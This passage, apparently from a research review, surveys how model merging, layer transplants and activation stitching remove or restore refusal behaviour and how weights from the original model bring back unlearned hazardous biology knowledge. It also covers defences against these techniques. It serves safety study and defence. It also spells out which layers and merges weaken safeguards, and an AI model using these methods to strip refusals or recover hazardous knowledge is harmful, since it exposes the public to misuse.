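Two of the Mistral merges scored three or four points below MAmmoTH itself, and a merge of three models fell much further below its lowest-scoring parent. The parents (Mistral, MAmmoTH and another mathematics model, WizardMath) scored 91.6, 65.0 and 80.0, while the TIES merge from the automated search on field questions scored 49.1. A merged model's safety score need not fall between those of its parents.

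Safety data recovered much of the lost safety with little effect on accuracy. With TIES, the merge that used the data was slightly more accurate in science than the hand-searched one (54.2% against 53.7%) and slightly less accurate in biomedicine (73.6% against 74.1%). The quality of the questions also caused some of the damage. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the model-written biomedical questions with real ones, the Llama merge tuned for biomedicine alone rose from 79.8 to 89.7 in safety and became slightly more accurate. Tuning for a skill evidently does not have to reduce safety that much. The safety-data remedy requires at least one well-aligned parent, and a person who wants to remove the safeguard has no reason to use it.

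These experiments also include the donors' own scores, which show how much each merge gained over its donor. In science, MAmmoTH scored 53.1% and the hand-searched TIES merge scored 53.7%. In biomedicine, OpenBioLLM scored 71.8% and the corresponding merge scored 74.1%. That merge also gave safe replies far more often than OpenBioLLM did, so OpenBioLLM itself would have been the better choice for someone who wanted an unsafe biomedical model.

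The benchmark in *When Skills Meet Safety* tested donors whose refusals had been removed. In two strongly aligned models, compliance with plainly worded harmful requests rose steadily with the donor's share, from under a fifth to more than half, while mathematical ability held up. In a third model, which had weaker alignment to begin with, even a harmless mathematics donor raised compliance. Results from the four merging methods differed by no more than 3.5 percentage points, so the paper attributes the effect to the task vector rather than the algorithm.

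The methods may agree simply because the benchmark measures the donor's changes from the aligned model itself and adds one donor at a time. Each merge then has only one task vector, so TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve and every method just adds some share of the same change. Hammoud and colleagues define their two-model merges in the same way, which would explain why TIES and DARE-TIES never differ by more than one point in their table. The methods can differ much more when both parents have task vectors measured from a common base.

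Adding the donor's whole vector only reproduces the donor, so the benchmark shows how easily a merge erodes refusals but does not show that a merge offers more than the donor alone. Merging does not destroy refusals by itself. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) merged fine-tuned models that were all aligned, within each of six model families, and none of the merged models complied with any of the plainly worded harmful requests.

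### A merge in which refusal survived

Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, merged two models that had learned different parts of safety. Both started from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model. The researchers trained one on WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, to refuse harmful requests. They trained the other on CARES, a set of medical prompts, to grade how harmful a prompt is on a four-level scale. The grader is less aligned only in the sense that it almost never refuses adversarial prompts.

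They combined the two models in equal shares. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model did not refuse.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Adversarial prompts refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
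| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The midpoint between the parents' refusal rates on adversarial prompts was about 44%, but all four merged models refused more than 80%. The merged models almost entirely lost the ability to grade harm, and even the best scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. They must often have produced something other than a valid grade, quite possibly a refusal.

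Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the lengths of the task vectors. The refuser had trained on almost 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000. In each layer, the refuser's vector was four to five times as long as the grader's (0.84 to 1.41, against 0.20 to 0.35). The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011. By the formula given earlier, their sum would point almost entirely along the refuser's vector.

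The differences between methods are also consistent with this. Every layer had a cosine similarity above 0.99987 with the starting model, an angle of less than one degree, so SLERP was nearly identical to plain averaging and gave nearly the same scores. With TIES, the refuser's change set the sign in 73.5% of conflicts. Both methods that choose signs reduced grading to under 1%, while averaging and SLERP left some of it.

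To test the explanation, they retrained the refuser on only 9,000 examples, which made large changes to its weights about forty times rarer, and repeated the merges. Grading fell slightly under averaging and SLERP, to 10.5%, and from 0.6% to 0.4% under TIES, though it should have recovered if length were the whole explanation. Refusal weakened to 58.8% with averaging and SLERP and to 69.2% with TIES. DARE-TIES reversed its earlier result, producing the best grader, at 20.0%, and the worst refuser, at 29.2%.

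The matched run supports part of the explanation. Smaller changes from refusal training made refusal less dominant, so vector length appears to affect which behaviour survives. But grading still collapsed under three methods when the amounts of data were equal, so something besides the difference in data must have contributed. Choudhary and colleagues also note that the retrained refuser was weaker before any merge, at 77.0% instead of 88.0%, so the run changed both the length of the vector and the strength of the behaviour. They propose merging the original models after rescaling their vectors to equal length.

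Grading may also be a fragile skill that fails when the grader's vector is halved. It requires one exact answer out of four, while refusing is a broad behaviour that a model can probably still perform after its training has lost much of its precision. Merging the grader with the untouched starting model would test this, since it halves the grader's vector without adding any refusal training.

The experiment is somewhat encouraging for people who build safeguards, because it shows that a strongly trained tendency to refuse can survive an equal merge with a model that hardly refuses. But it covered only a single model of a billion parameters and one pair of skills. The grader had also never learned to comply with harmful requests. A donor trained to comply would bring changes that work directly against refusal, as the stripped donors in *When Skills Meet Safety* did.

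### Mixing an instruction-tuned model with its base

An attacker may not need a specially prepared donor, since the base model is often public. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged instruction-tuned models with their own bases for a benign purpose. Instruction tuning makes models overconfident, so their stated probabilities no longer match how often they are right. Merging restored part of the lost calibration and often improved accuracy too. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one merge of Gemma-3-12B scored 44.3%, against 39.8% for the instruction-tuned parent and 42.4% for the base.

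They also measured how merging affected safety, using nine mixtures each for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. ToxiGen tests for toxic text about minority groups, and a higher score is safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and a higher score means more hazardous knowledge.

| Model | ToxiGen (safer if higher) | WMDP (more hazardous if higher) |
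|---|---|---|
| Gemma, base | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| Gemma, nine merges | 43.2 to 58.2 | 57.2 to 58.8 |
| Gemma, instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen, base | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen, nine merges | 57.8 to 59.3 | 60.7 to 62.5 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The toxicity scores did not decline in proportion to the base model's share. Even the safest Gemma merge had lost about two-thirds of the gain from instruction tuning, and every Qwen merge had lost all of it. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, because the instruction-tuned models already had about as much of it as their base models. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that refusal training leaves knowledge in place. Neither test measures whether a model carries out harmful requests. A model can avoid toxic remarks and still help with an attack, or the reverse, so the sweep is weaker evidence about refusals than the experiments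 by Hammoud and colleagues.

### Is the public base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that these losses create no new danger because the base model is already available to everybody, including people who want a model without safety training. They call the base model the "Safety Floor" and maintain that any merge between it and its instruction-tuned version is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". On this view, such a merge moves the instruction-tuned model part of the way back towards a model that the developer has already released.

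The argument is fairly persuasive for knowledge. The merges scored at most 2.6 points above the base on WMDP, so anyone who wanted only the hazardous facts in these models could have got nearly all of them from the base. The argument also follows the same reasoning as the test of marginal risk.

The word "inherently" is too strong, though. The arithmetic of merging doesn't keep a merged model's behaviour between that of its two parents, and Hammoud and colleagues found merged models that were less safe than any of the models that went into them. In the sweep itself, all nine Qwen merges scored 1 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. Differences that small may not matter in practice, but they don't support a guarantee.

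A more serious objection is that the floor argument leaves out ability. It compares how willing two models are to produce harmful material, but not how useful they would be to someone who asked for it. The base and the merge can differ greatly in usefulness, as Hu and colleagues' own results show for one of the Gemma mixtures.

| Gemma-3-12B | ToxiGen | Instruction following (IFEval) | Hard mathematics (MATH, level 5) |
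|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.2 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| One merge | 58.2 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | 86.4 | 77.1 | 55.8 |

The merged model lost most of the improvement in toxicity but kept nearly all the improvement in mathematics and instruction following. Its toxicity score is somewhat safer than the base model's, so it is above the supposed floor. It is also far more capable than the base model, and its capabilities came from the protected model. If refusals weaken as the toxicity score did, someone misusing the merged model would gain something the base model could not provide.

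The argument therefore holds when the base model can already do what the misuser wants, but not when the protected model learned to do it after pretraining. Developers now put much of their effort into that later training, especially for reasoning and agentic work, so a finished model can be much more capable than its base. We also cannot infer much from a public base about the risk of merging in another donor, such as a specialist model with knowledge that neither the base nor the protected model has.

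A better baseline for measuring added risk would be the most capable related model without safeguards that people can already download. For a popular model, this may be a version of the finished assistant fine-tuned to stop refusing, and merging with the base model would then add little risk. Soon after a release, no such version may exist, and the base model, if the developer published it, is the obvious source of unprotected weights. Hu and colleagues urge anyone who uses their method to test the merged model thoroughly for safety. To measure the added risk, those tests would have to give the base, merged and protected models the same harmful tasks and score how useful each model's help was, as well as whether it refused.

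## Exchanging layers between an aligned model and its base

A layer transplant takes each layer or module of the hybrid unchanged from one parent, whereas a merge blends the parents' weights. If refusal depended on a few layers, someone could swap those for base layers and keep the rest of the protected model. In most models that researchers have tested, removing refusal required replacing far more than a few layers.

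### Layer swapping between languages

The technique comes from work on languages other than English. Training data for mathematics is plentiful in English but scarce in languages such as Telugu. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tuned some copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and others on general instructions in the target language. They then combined the first and last few layers of a language-tuned copy with the middle layers of a maths-tuned copy. They reasoned that the outer layers convert text to and from an internal representation close to English, and that most of the mathematical improvement is in the middle layers.

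The table gives average percentages of correct answers on MGSM, a set of translated grade-school maths problems.

| Language | Original model | Language expert | Maths expert | Average of the two experts | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

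In Swahili and Telugu the hybrid beat both of its parents. In Bengali and Japanese it did worse than the maths expert alone.

An earlier step in the same work is closer to removing a safeguard. Bandarkar and colleagues transplanted base layers into a fine-tuned model by resetting the first five and last two layers of a maths expert to their pretrained values. The expert kept its improvement, apparently because the changes that mattered were in other layers.

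These experts were trained only briefly, on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. Bandarkar and colleagues suspected that the experts would diverge with longer training, so that a hybrid would need a buffer of averaged layers at each join. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained reasoning models in six languages from one base, on about ten billion tokens each, and their hybrids worked without a buffer. Models that reasoned in their own language scored slightly below models trained to reason in English. Moving a run of middle layers from the English model closed 83% to 89% of that gap in French and German, all of it in Spanish, 60% in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. But the run that suited the other four languages made about 60% of the Chinese reasoning switch to English, so the researchers had to use a shorter run for Chinese. Models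 trained from the same base can evidently stay compatible through a good deal of training, though the best place to join them differs from pair to pair.

It is unclear why this works so well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025) found that training an expert with some layers frozen gave worse results than training all the layers and then discarding some of the changes. It conjectures that the effects of the two experts' updates are nearly additive.

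Swapping layers can also transfer safety. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) combines an English safety expert with experts in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. For each layer, the method compares how much training changed the two experts. It takes the layer from one expert if the difference is clear and averages the two layers if it isn't. On translated harmful prompts, the Llama language experts gave unsafe answers 53.9% of the time on average, and the combined models 31.4%. The Korean rate fell from 57.9% to 12.8%, but the Swahili rate fell only from 58.5% to 48.8%. Swapping a fixed set of layers did almost as well by the same judge's count, averaging 31.5%, though choosing layers by how much they changed had a somewhat larger advantage under a second judge.

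### Moving refusal into an unaligned model

*Localizing Safety Alignment* moved parts of two safety-trained models into matching models without that training, to see which parts were responsible for refusals. The safety-trained models were RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of a DeepSeek reasoning model, and a relative of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers kept up to 30 prompts from each of three sets of harmful prompts, choosing ones that the safe model refused and its counterpart answered, so the safe model starts out refusing all of them and the counterpart none. The table shows how many prompts the counterpart refused after receiving only the safe model's attention weights or only its MLP weights.

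| Prompt set | RealSafe pair, attention | RealSafe pair, MLP | Llama pair, attention | Llama pair, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

The MLP weights transferred at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. In a larger test on the RealSafe pair, with 100 prompts, the MLP weights transferred 61 refusals and the attention weights transferred 8. However, the MLP matrices in these architectures hold several times as many weights as the attention matrices, and the study did not correct for that. It therefore shows that most of the transferable refusal came from the MLP weights as a group, but not that an individual MLP weight matters more than an individual attention weight.

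A counterpart with the safe model's attention weights has essentially the same layers as a safe model with the counterpart's MLP weights. The larger test therefore implies that replacing the safe model's MLP weights with the counterpart's would eliminate 92 of its 100 refusals, while replacing its attention weights would eliminate 39.

Transferring the MLP weights transferred unwanted refusals too. In the larger test, the hybrid also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts that were chosen because the safe model had wrongly refused them.

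The researchers then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added the safe model's blocks one at a time, choosing at each step the block that produced the most refusals. The same block, about a third of the way up the network, came first in all six searches. In five of the six, adding another safe block reduced refusals at some point. On TwinPrompt, the RealSafe hybrid reached 24 refusals with six blocks and fell to 19 with all seven. This can happen because each layer's input depends on the layers below it, so a block that increases refusals in one combination may reduce them in another.

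Some of these reversals may be due to chance. The search kept the best of several candidates on the same 30 prompts, which makes the intermediate hybrids look better than they are. This doesn't apply to the last step, where only one candidate remained. The models also generated their answers with some randomness. On the 100-prompt set, the last block reduced refusals only from 64 to 61.

The test prompts exclude every harmful prompt that both parents refuse or both answer, so 61 out of 100 is the share of the parents' disagreement that the transplant carried over, not the refusal rate a user would see. The test would also miss any refusals that the counterpart already had and a hybrid lost. The samples are small, so 15 refusals out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The difference between MLP and attention is large enough to hold despite the small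 samples, but the ranking of blocks is less certain, since the best single block in the larger test produced 13 refusals and the runner-up 11.

In the Llama pair, the safe model was apparently fine-tuned from Llama's instruction-tuned version, while its counterpart appears to be the base model. Some of what the transplants moved may therefore have been the effects of ordinary instruction training.

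### Stitching activations

In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (November 2026) ran an aligned model and its base on the same text. They replaced the aligned model's residual stream after a chosen layer with the base model's, then let the aligned model's remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this at different depths.

This procedure is equivalent to building a hybrid. Call the donor's layers D₁ to D_L and the protected model's layers P₁ to P_L, and let x be the input. The protected model normally computes

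P_L(… P₂(P₁(x)) …).

Stitching after layer ℓ throws away what P₁ to P_ℓ produced and supplies the donor's result instead:

P_L(… P_{ℓ+1}(D_ℓ(… D₁(x) …)) …).

A model with the donor's first ℓ layers and the protected model's remaining layers computes exactly this.

The equivalence holds only if the stitch covers every token, including those the model writes. Attention lets each new token draw on what the same layer computed for earlier tokens. If the stitch covers only the prompt, the answer passes through the protected model's own lower layers, whereas a hybrid model would run the prompt and the answer through the same layers. With Llama-2-7B, the chat model kept refusing at every depth when the stitch covered only the prompt, but its refusals almost disappeared when the stitch also covered the answer, once it was deep enough.

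Sharma and Trivedi tested six base and aligned pairs, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo families, on 100 harmful requests. A language model labelled each answer as refusal, compliance or degenerate (empty, repetitive or otherwise not a real attempt). The refusal rate fell in all six pairs as the join moved up the network. It fell almost to zero in two pairs, by about half in three, and least in the sixth, whose base model already refused many of the requests.

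The depth at which refusal had fallen halfway to the base model's level ranged from about 31% of the network to about 88%. These figures are rough. For two of the pairs, the halfway point is at noticeably shallower layers in the paper's appendix than in the main text. Still, the range is far too wide for one depth to work for all models.

Supplying foreign activations might simply break the model, so the experiment needed controls. The table shows percentages of refusals, compliant answers and degenerate answers for three pairs, each stitched at a layer where refusal had dropped substantially. (A few rows fall short of 100 because some answers were off topic.)

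| What the upper layers received | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Tülu-3-8B, built on Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aligned model's own activations | 97 / 3 / 0 | 93 / 4 / 3 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| The base model's activations | 28 / 34 / 38 | 56 / 41 / 3 | 61 / 18 / 17 |
| Random noise of equal size, added to its own | 98 / 1 / 1 | 93 / 6 / 1 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| The base model's activations for unrelated text | 0 / 0 / 97 | 0 / 0 / 96 | 0 / 0 / 95 |

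Adding noise as large as the difference between the two models left refusal intact, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the effect. Activations for unrelated text turned the output into gibberish, so the upper layers need the base model's activations for the same request. Adding the same average difference between the models at every token left Llama-2-7B refusing 94% of the time. The reversal therefore depends on what the base model computed for each token.

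The second row also shows that, although Llama-2-7B's refusal rate fell by 69 points, more than half of the lost refusals became degenerate text. Deeper stitches in this model produced even more degenerate answers, which Sharma and Trivedi exclude from the rates they plot for each depth. The other five pairs remained mostly coherent, with at most 10% degenerate answers overall.

A stitch replaces every layer below the join, so they also tested whether replacing a smaller window of consecutive layers would be enough. In Llama-2-7B, replacing one, two or four layers with base layers made no difference wherever the window was, and refusal stayed between 94% and 99%. Some windows of eight layers, a quarter of the network, reduced it to about a third. Eight layers were not enough in the Qwen and Tülu models, where refusal never fell below 88% and 72% respectively. Refusal evidently depends on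 several layers together, and the remaining layers can make up for the loss of a few.

How the developer trained the refusals also matters. In a controlled comparison, Sharma and Trivedi taught two base models to refuse, using the same examples but different training methods. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, exchanging between 12 and 20 of its 32 layers was enough to bring refusal halfway down. When they updated all the weights, refusal fell that far only after 30 or 31 layers were exchanged, or not at all, and at those depths the model mostly produced broken text. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal learned through full training held at every depth. These models learned little besides refusal, so the comparison does not explain the differences between released models, but it suggests that updating all the weights makes this kind of hybrid harder to build.

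### Installing, removing and storing refusal

The claim that moving certain layers into an unaligned model can make it refuse is different from the claim that replacing certain layers of an aligned model can stop it refusing. Evidence for either claim does not establish that refusal resides in those layers and that protecting them would therefore protect the behaviour.

Suppose a lower layer marks a request as harmful and an upper layer turns the mark into a refusal. Replacing either layer removes the refusal, although neither produces it alone. Moving just the lower layer into another model installs refusal only if that model already has something that responds to the mark.

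To test whether aligned layers could install a behaviour in the base model, Sharma and Trivedi reversed the stitch, putting aligned layers below and base layers above. In the Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu pairs, fully installing refusal took as many aligned layers as halving it took base layers. Llama-2-7B needed about four more layers to install most of its refusals than to remove half of them. Base activations changed the aligned models' sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, at early layers, but in two pairs the reverse stitch did not reproduce the aligned behaviour in the base model at any depth. Sharma and Trivedi therefore warn that a behaviour reversing at some layer does not show that training put it below that layer.

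In October 2026, Lee, Lee and colleagues tested the third claim directly in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They removed the refusals of six aligned models by fine-tuning them on up to 100 harmful examples. They then stitched the original model's activations into the damaged one at every token, which amounts to a hybrid with original layers below and damaged layers above. Refusal returned abruptly once the join passed a certain depth, even though the layers above were still damaged, so the layers below that depth looked like the ones to protect.

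They froze all the layers up to that depth and repeated the attack with 100 examples, training only the layers above. Refusal fell from at least 91% to between 0% and 4% in all six models, so intact lower layers were not enough to preserve it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which original activations restored refusal moved from about the middle of the network to near the top. Changes to the upper layers can therefore be enough to abolish refusal, although they were not in the first attack.

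The frozen layers' weights were unchanged, but the model no longer refused. These layers may still store something relevant to refusal, because later layers can override a signal that is still there. However, the result shows that finding which layers bring refusal back when restored is a poor way to decide which layers to protect.

Freezing gave some protection. With five harmful examples, it kept Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate at 91% to 96%, compared with at most 5% without it, but the protection had collapsed by 25 examples. A safety classifier also rated fewer answers unsafe after attacks with freezing, even where explicit refusals had disappeared. Many of those answers restated the request and remarked that it was illegal or unethical. Lee and colleagues used one harmful dataset and one kind of training, so other attacks might spread the damage differently.

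Their attacker trains the model. Someone making a graft does no training, but can use a donor model that someone else has trained. A developer who hardened only the lower layers would therefore still be vulnerable to grafted upper layers that had been trained to comply with whatever the lower layers produce.

### What the hybrid adds to the base model

Sharma and Trivedi count a stitch as successful when the aligned model behaves like its base again. The closer the match, the less the stitch adds for anyone who could have downloaded the base instead.

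The number of layers replaced gives a rough idea of what remains of the aligned model. In three of the six pairs, refusal had fallen halfway only when more than half of the layers came from the base. The most resistant pair required about 88%, which leaves roughly four of 32 layers from the protected model. Such a hybrid can keep few of the skills learned after pretraining, unless those skills lie in the last few layers.

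Other improvements faded along with refusal as the join moved up. The share of correct answers fell by almost half on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, which tests everyday inference. Some of the later training still showed in the answers of Qwen2.5-7B and Tülu hybrids joined near the top, as the judge found only about half of them closer to the base model's answers than to the aligned model's. The experiment did not measure whether the surviving training made the hybrids' compliant answers more useful.

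Base models also refuse some harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three base checkpoints on 200 harmful requests, and all three refused a noticeable share. The paper suggests that filtered or safety-oriented pretraining data may be the cause. In Sharma and Trivedi's controlled comparison, the Qwen base refused 40% of harmful requests before any refusal training, and the Llama base refused 4%. Grafting layers from a base like Qwen's also transfers its tendency to refuse.

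Pairs that lose refusal at a shallow join are the most promising for an attacker, because the hybrid then keeps most of the protected model. Of the two shallowest pairs, Llama-2-7B produced largely broken output. The other rarely refused and stayed mostly coherent, so it is the clearest candidate for a hybrid that improves on its base. Nobody has published its scores on mathematics, code or the quality of harmful help.

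Evidence from other tasks shows that a hybrid can lose one trained behaviour and keep part of another. Sharma and Trivedi stitched activations from a clean model into a 14-billion-parameter model that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. At one depth, misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 35.6% to 5.0%, but the score for medical advice reached only 58, against 82 for the clean model, so part of the narrow training had survived. This worked only in a narrow range of depths, and refusal and useful skills might not separate in the same way.

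*Beyond Learning* (Yoon, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested a case closer to this one by transplanting modules between Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version. Moving modules from whichever model was better at mathematics into the other raised the weaker model's accuracy to as much as 2.33 times its starting level. That was the best result from many settings on just 50 questions, where going from three correct answers to seven would give the same ratio. At best the hybrid matched the stronger parent, and the study did not measure refusal. The result makes a useful hybrid plausible, but does not show that one can combine a protected model's skills with its base's willingness to answer.

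### Training a model to withstand stitching

A hybrid would be less useful to an attacker if its upper layers learned to refuse even when they receive base activations. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this with 70 harmful prompts. They stitched base activations into the prompt and the first ten tokens of the answer, then trained the model to interrupt itself and continue with a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary requests with helpful answers to keep the model from refusing everything.

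On 312 new harmful prompts, refusal under the same ten-token stitch rose from 54.8% to 95.4%. Ordinary refusal training on the same prompts reached only 60.6%, so most of the gain came from the stitching. Training at a single layer also protected the others, with refusal staying at 95% or higher at every layer tested.

A ten-token stitch differs from a real hybrid because the model's own lower layers take over again after the tenth token and can help it recover. A hybrid permanently loses those layers and whatever the defensive training taught them. Sharma and Trivedi also kept the stitch in place for the whole answer, which is the fairer test of a graft. The table compares the two stitch lengths for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest that the model answered. All figures are percentages.

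| Training | Refused, ten-token stitch | Refused, whole-answer stitch | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 35.3 | 87.6 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 60.6 | 43.5 | 85.6 |
| Training against stitching | 95.4 | 65.1 | 77.1 |
| Training to recover from harmful openings | 96.9 | 83.8 | 74.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 98.4 | 97.9 | 36.8 |

Training against stitching raised the refusal rate to 65.1% for the equivalent of a hybrid, so about a third of harmful requests still succeeded. Two existing methods did better. One trains the model to return to refusing after an answer has begun harmfully. The other, latent adversarial training, teaches it to refuse while an adversary disturbs its internal activations. Latent adversarial training stopped nearly all harmful requests, but the model then refused most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and its instruction-following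 score fell from 62.5% to 43.1%. Training against stitching slightly improved general knowledge and instruction following, so its main drawback was the ten-point drop on harmless prompts.

The defence failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The same training raised refusal under a whole-answer stitch only from 1.9% to 3.1%, and no other training method exceeded 5%. This may be partly because the join was higher in this model, which left fewer trained layers above it. The share of harmless XSTest prompts the model answered still fell from 63.2% to 49.7%.

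The evaluation covered stitched base activations and 26 jailbreak techniques, against which average refusal in the Llama 3.1 model rose from 51.0% to 74.6%. It did not cover averaging with the base, subtracting a safety vector, transplanting separate modules or further fine-tuning. It also did not test donors other than the base, such as a sibling model trained to comply. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can still be downloaded, so the method can protect a new model only if the developer applies it before the first release and keeps the undefended checkpoint private.

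## Restoring unlearned knowledge from the original model

Grafting weights from the original model (the checkpoint from just before unlearning) can restore an unlearned model's lost answers, often while part of the unlearning edit is still in place. It is much harder to tell whether the unlearned model had kept the knowledge or the donor supplied it.

### How three methods make a model forget

Researchers have applied RMU, ELM and SimNPO to the chat model Zephyr-7B to remove the biological knowledge that WMDP tests. All three methods train the model on forget text, which covers the hazardous subject, and retain text, which is other material that protects the rest of the model's abilities.

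**RMU**, or representation misdirection for unlearning, originated in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It scrambles the model's internal activity whenever hazardous text appears. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the current form. The developer picks one layer and a random direction u. Training pushes the layer's activations on forget text towards a fixed target, c·u, and holds its activations on retain text close to the original model's:

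loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + β‖h(retain) − h_original(retain)‖²

Here h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, c sets the length of the target and β sets the weight of the second term. Later layers receive much the same meaningless signal for any hazardous text. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which in Zephyr are layers 6 to 8. The first version of the method, called CUT, moved activations in a more meaningful direction, the one that separates a prompt addressed to a novice from one addressed to an expert.

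**ELM**, short for erasure of language memory, also contrasts novices with experts, but it works on the model's predictions. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, run the original model on a hazardous text three times: once as it stands, once after a line attributing it to an expert, and once after a line attributing it to a novice. The target probability of each next token t is then

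p_target(t) ∝ p(t) × [p(t | novice) / p(t | expert)]^η

where η sets the strength. Suppose that the model gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%, that the expert version gives them 80% and 20%, and that the novice version gives them 20% and 80%. With η = 1, the targets become about 9% and 91%. ELM trains small LoRA add-ons to match these targets, and only in layers 5 to 8. Further terms in the loss preserve the model's predictions on retain text and, in smaller models, its fluency.

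**SimNPO** lowers the probability of the forget text directly. Let s be the average log-probability per token that the model gives a forget passage. The loss that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, use in practice can be written as

loss = (2/β) log(1 + e^(βs))

with β now controlling how the pressure varies. As the passage becomes less likely, s falls, the loss approaches zero and the pressure on the weights fades. Gradient ascent has no such limit, which is why it can destroy a model. SimNPO changes every layer, and Fan and colleagues blame this for its higher cost in general knowledge. Zephyr's MMLU score fell from 59% to 48% with SimNPO, but only to 57% with RMU.

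### Early evidence on where unlearning acts

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, put parts of the original model back into an unlearned one to see which parts would restore the lost answers. They made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter. They did this separately with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on text to be forgotten with ordinary training on text to be retained.

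Their experiment treats each MLP as a memory. Its first part reads the residual stream and produces a list of coefficients. Its second part holds a list of value vectors, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. On this view the value vectors hold the facts and the coefficients decide which facts to use. Hong and colleagues restored three things separately, in windows of five consecutive layers:

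- the coefficients that the original model computed for the same question;
- the original value vectors, which are weights;
- the original outputs of the attention parts.

They measured success with a Knowledge Recovery Score, which compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token:

KRS = 1 − (error after restoration) / (error before restoration)

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model, averaged over 30 generated tokens and ten questions per concept. If unlearning produced an error of 10 and restoration reduced it to 2, the KRS would be 0.8. A score of 1 means the restored model predicts exactly as the original.

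Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every depth in both models. Restoring attention outputs raised both models' scores above 0.3. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers raised the score to at least 0.8, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the model retrieves the stored facts but left the facts themselves intact.

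The result for value vectors is the most certain. Undoing the changes to them made no difference, and the answers returned without it, so those changes cannot have caused the forgetting. This is also the only one of the three restorations that copies weights, so an attacker who transplanted only these weights would have gained nothing. The high scores for coefficients are harder to interpret. The original model computed those coefficients while reading the same question, and near the end of the network they largely determine which words the model is likely to produce, so restoring them may come close to supplying the answer.

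Unlearning methods also differ in which layers they act on. Hong and colleagues found the decisive changes near the output, but RMU and ELM must act much earlier because they train only early layers.

### Stitching the original into three unlearned models

After using activation stitching on refusals, Sharma and Trivedi applied it to public versions of Zephyr unlearned with RMU, ELM and SimNPO. They fed the original Zephyr's activations into each unlearned version and scored that version's answers to WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25%. They used 100 questions for the layer sweep and all 1,273 for the main comparisons. The original model answered 65.0% of the full set correctly.

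| Unlearned version | Layers changed by unlearning | Correct before stitching (%) | Layer of the stitch | Correct after stitching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 6 to 8 | 30.6 | 6 | 63.2 |
| ELM | 5 to 8 | 24.3 | 7 | 62.5 |
| SimNPO | all | 46.0 | 14 | 65.4 |

With RMU, accuracy jumped almost to the original level at layer 6, although two edited layers were still in use above the join. ELM recovered gradually and needed most of its edited layers replaced. SimNPO also recovered gradually and reached the original level between layers 11 and 13, but the public checkpoint had lost much less knowledge to begin with. Sharma and Trivedi measured 46% for this checkpoint, whereas Fan and colleagues reported 26% for SimNPO on the same benchmark.

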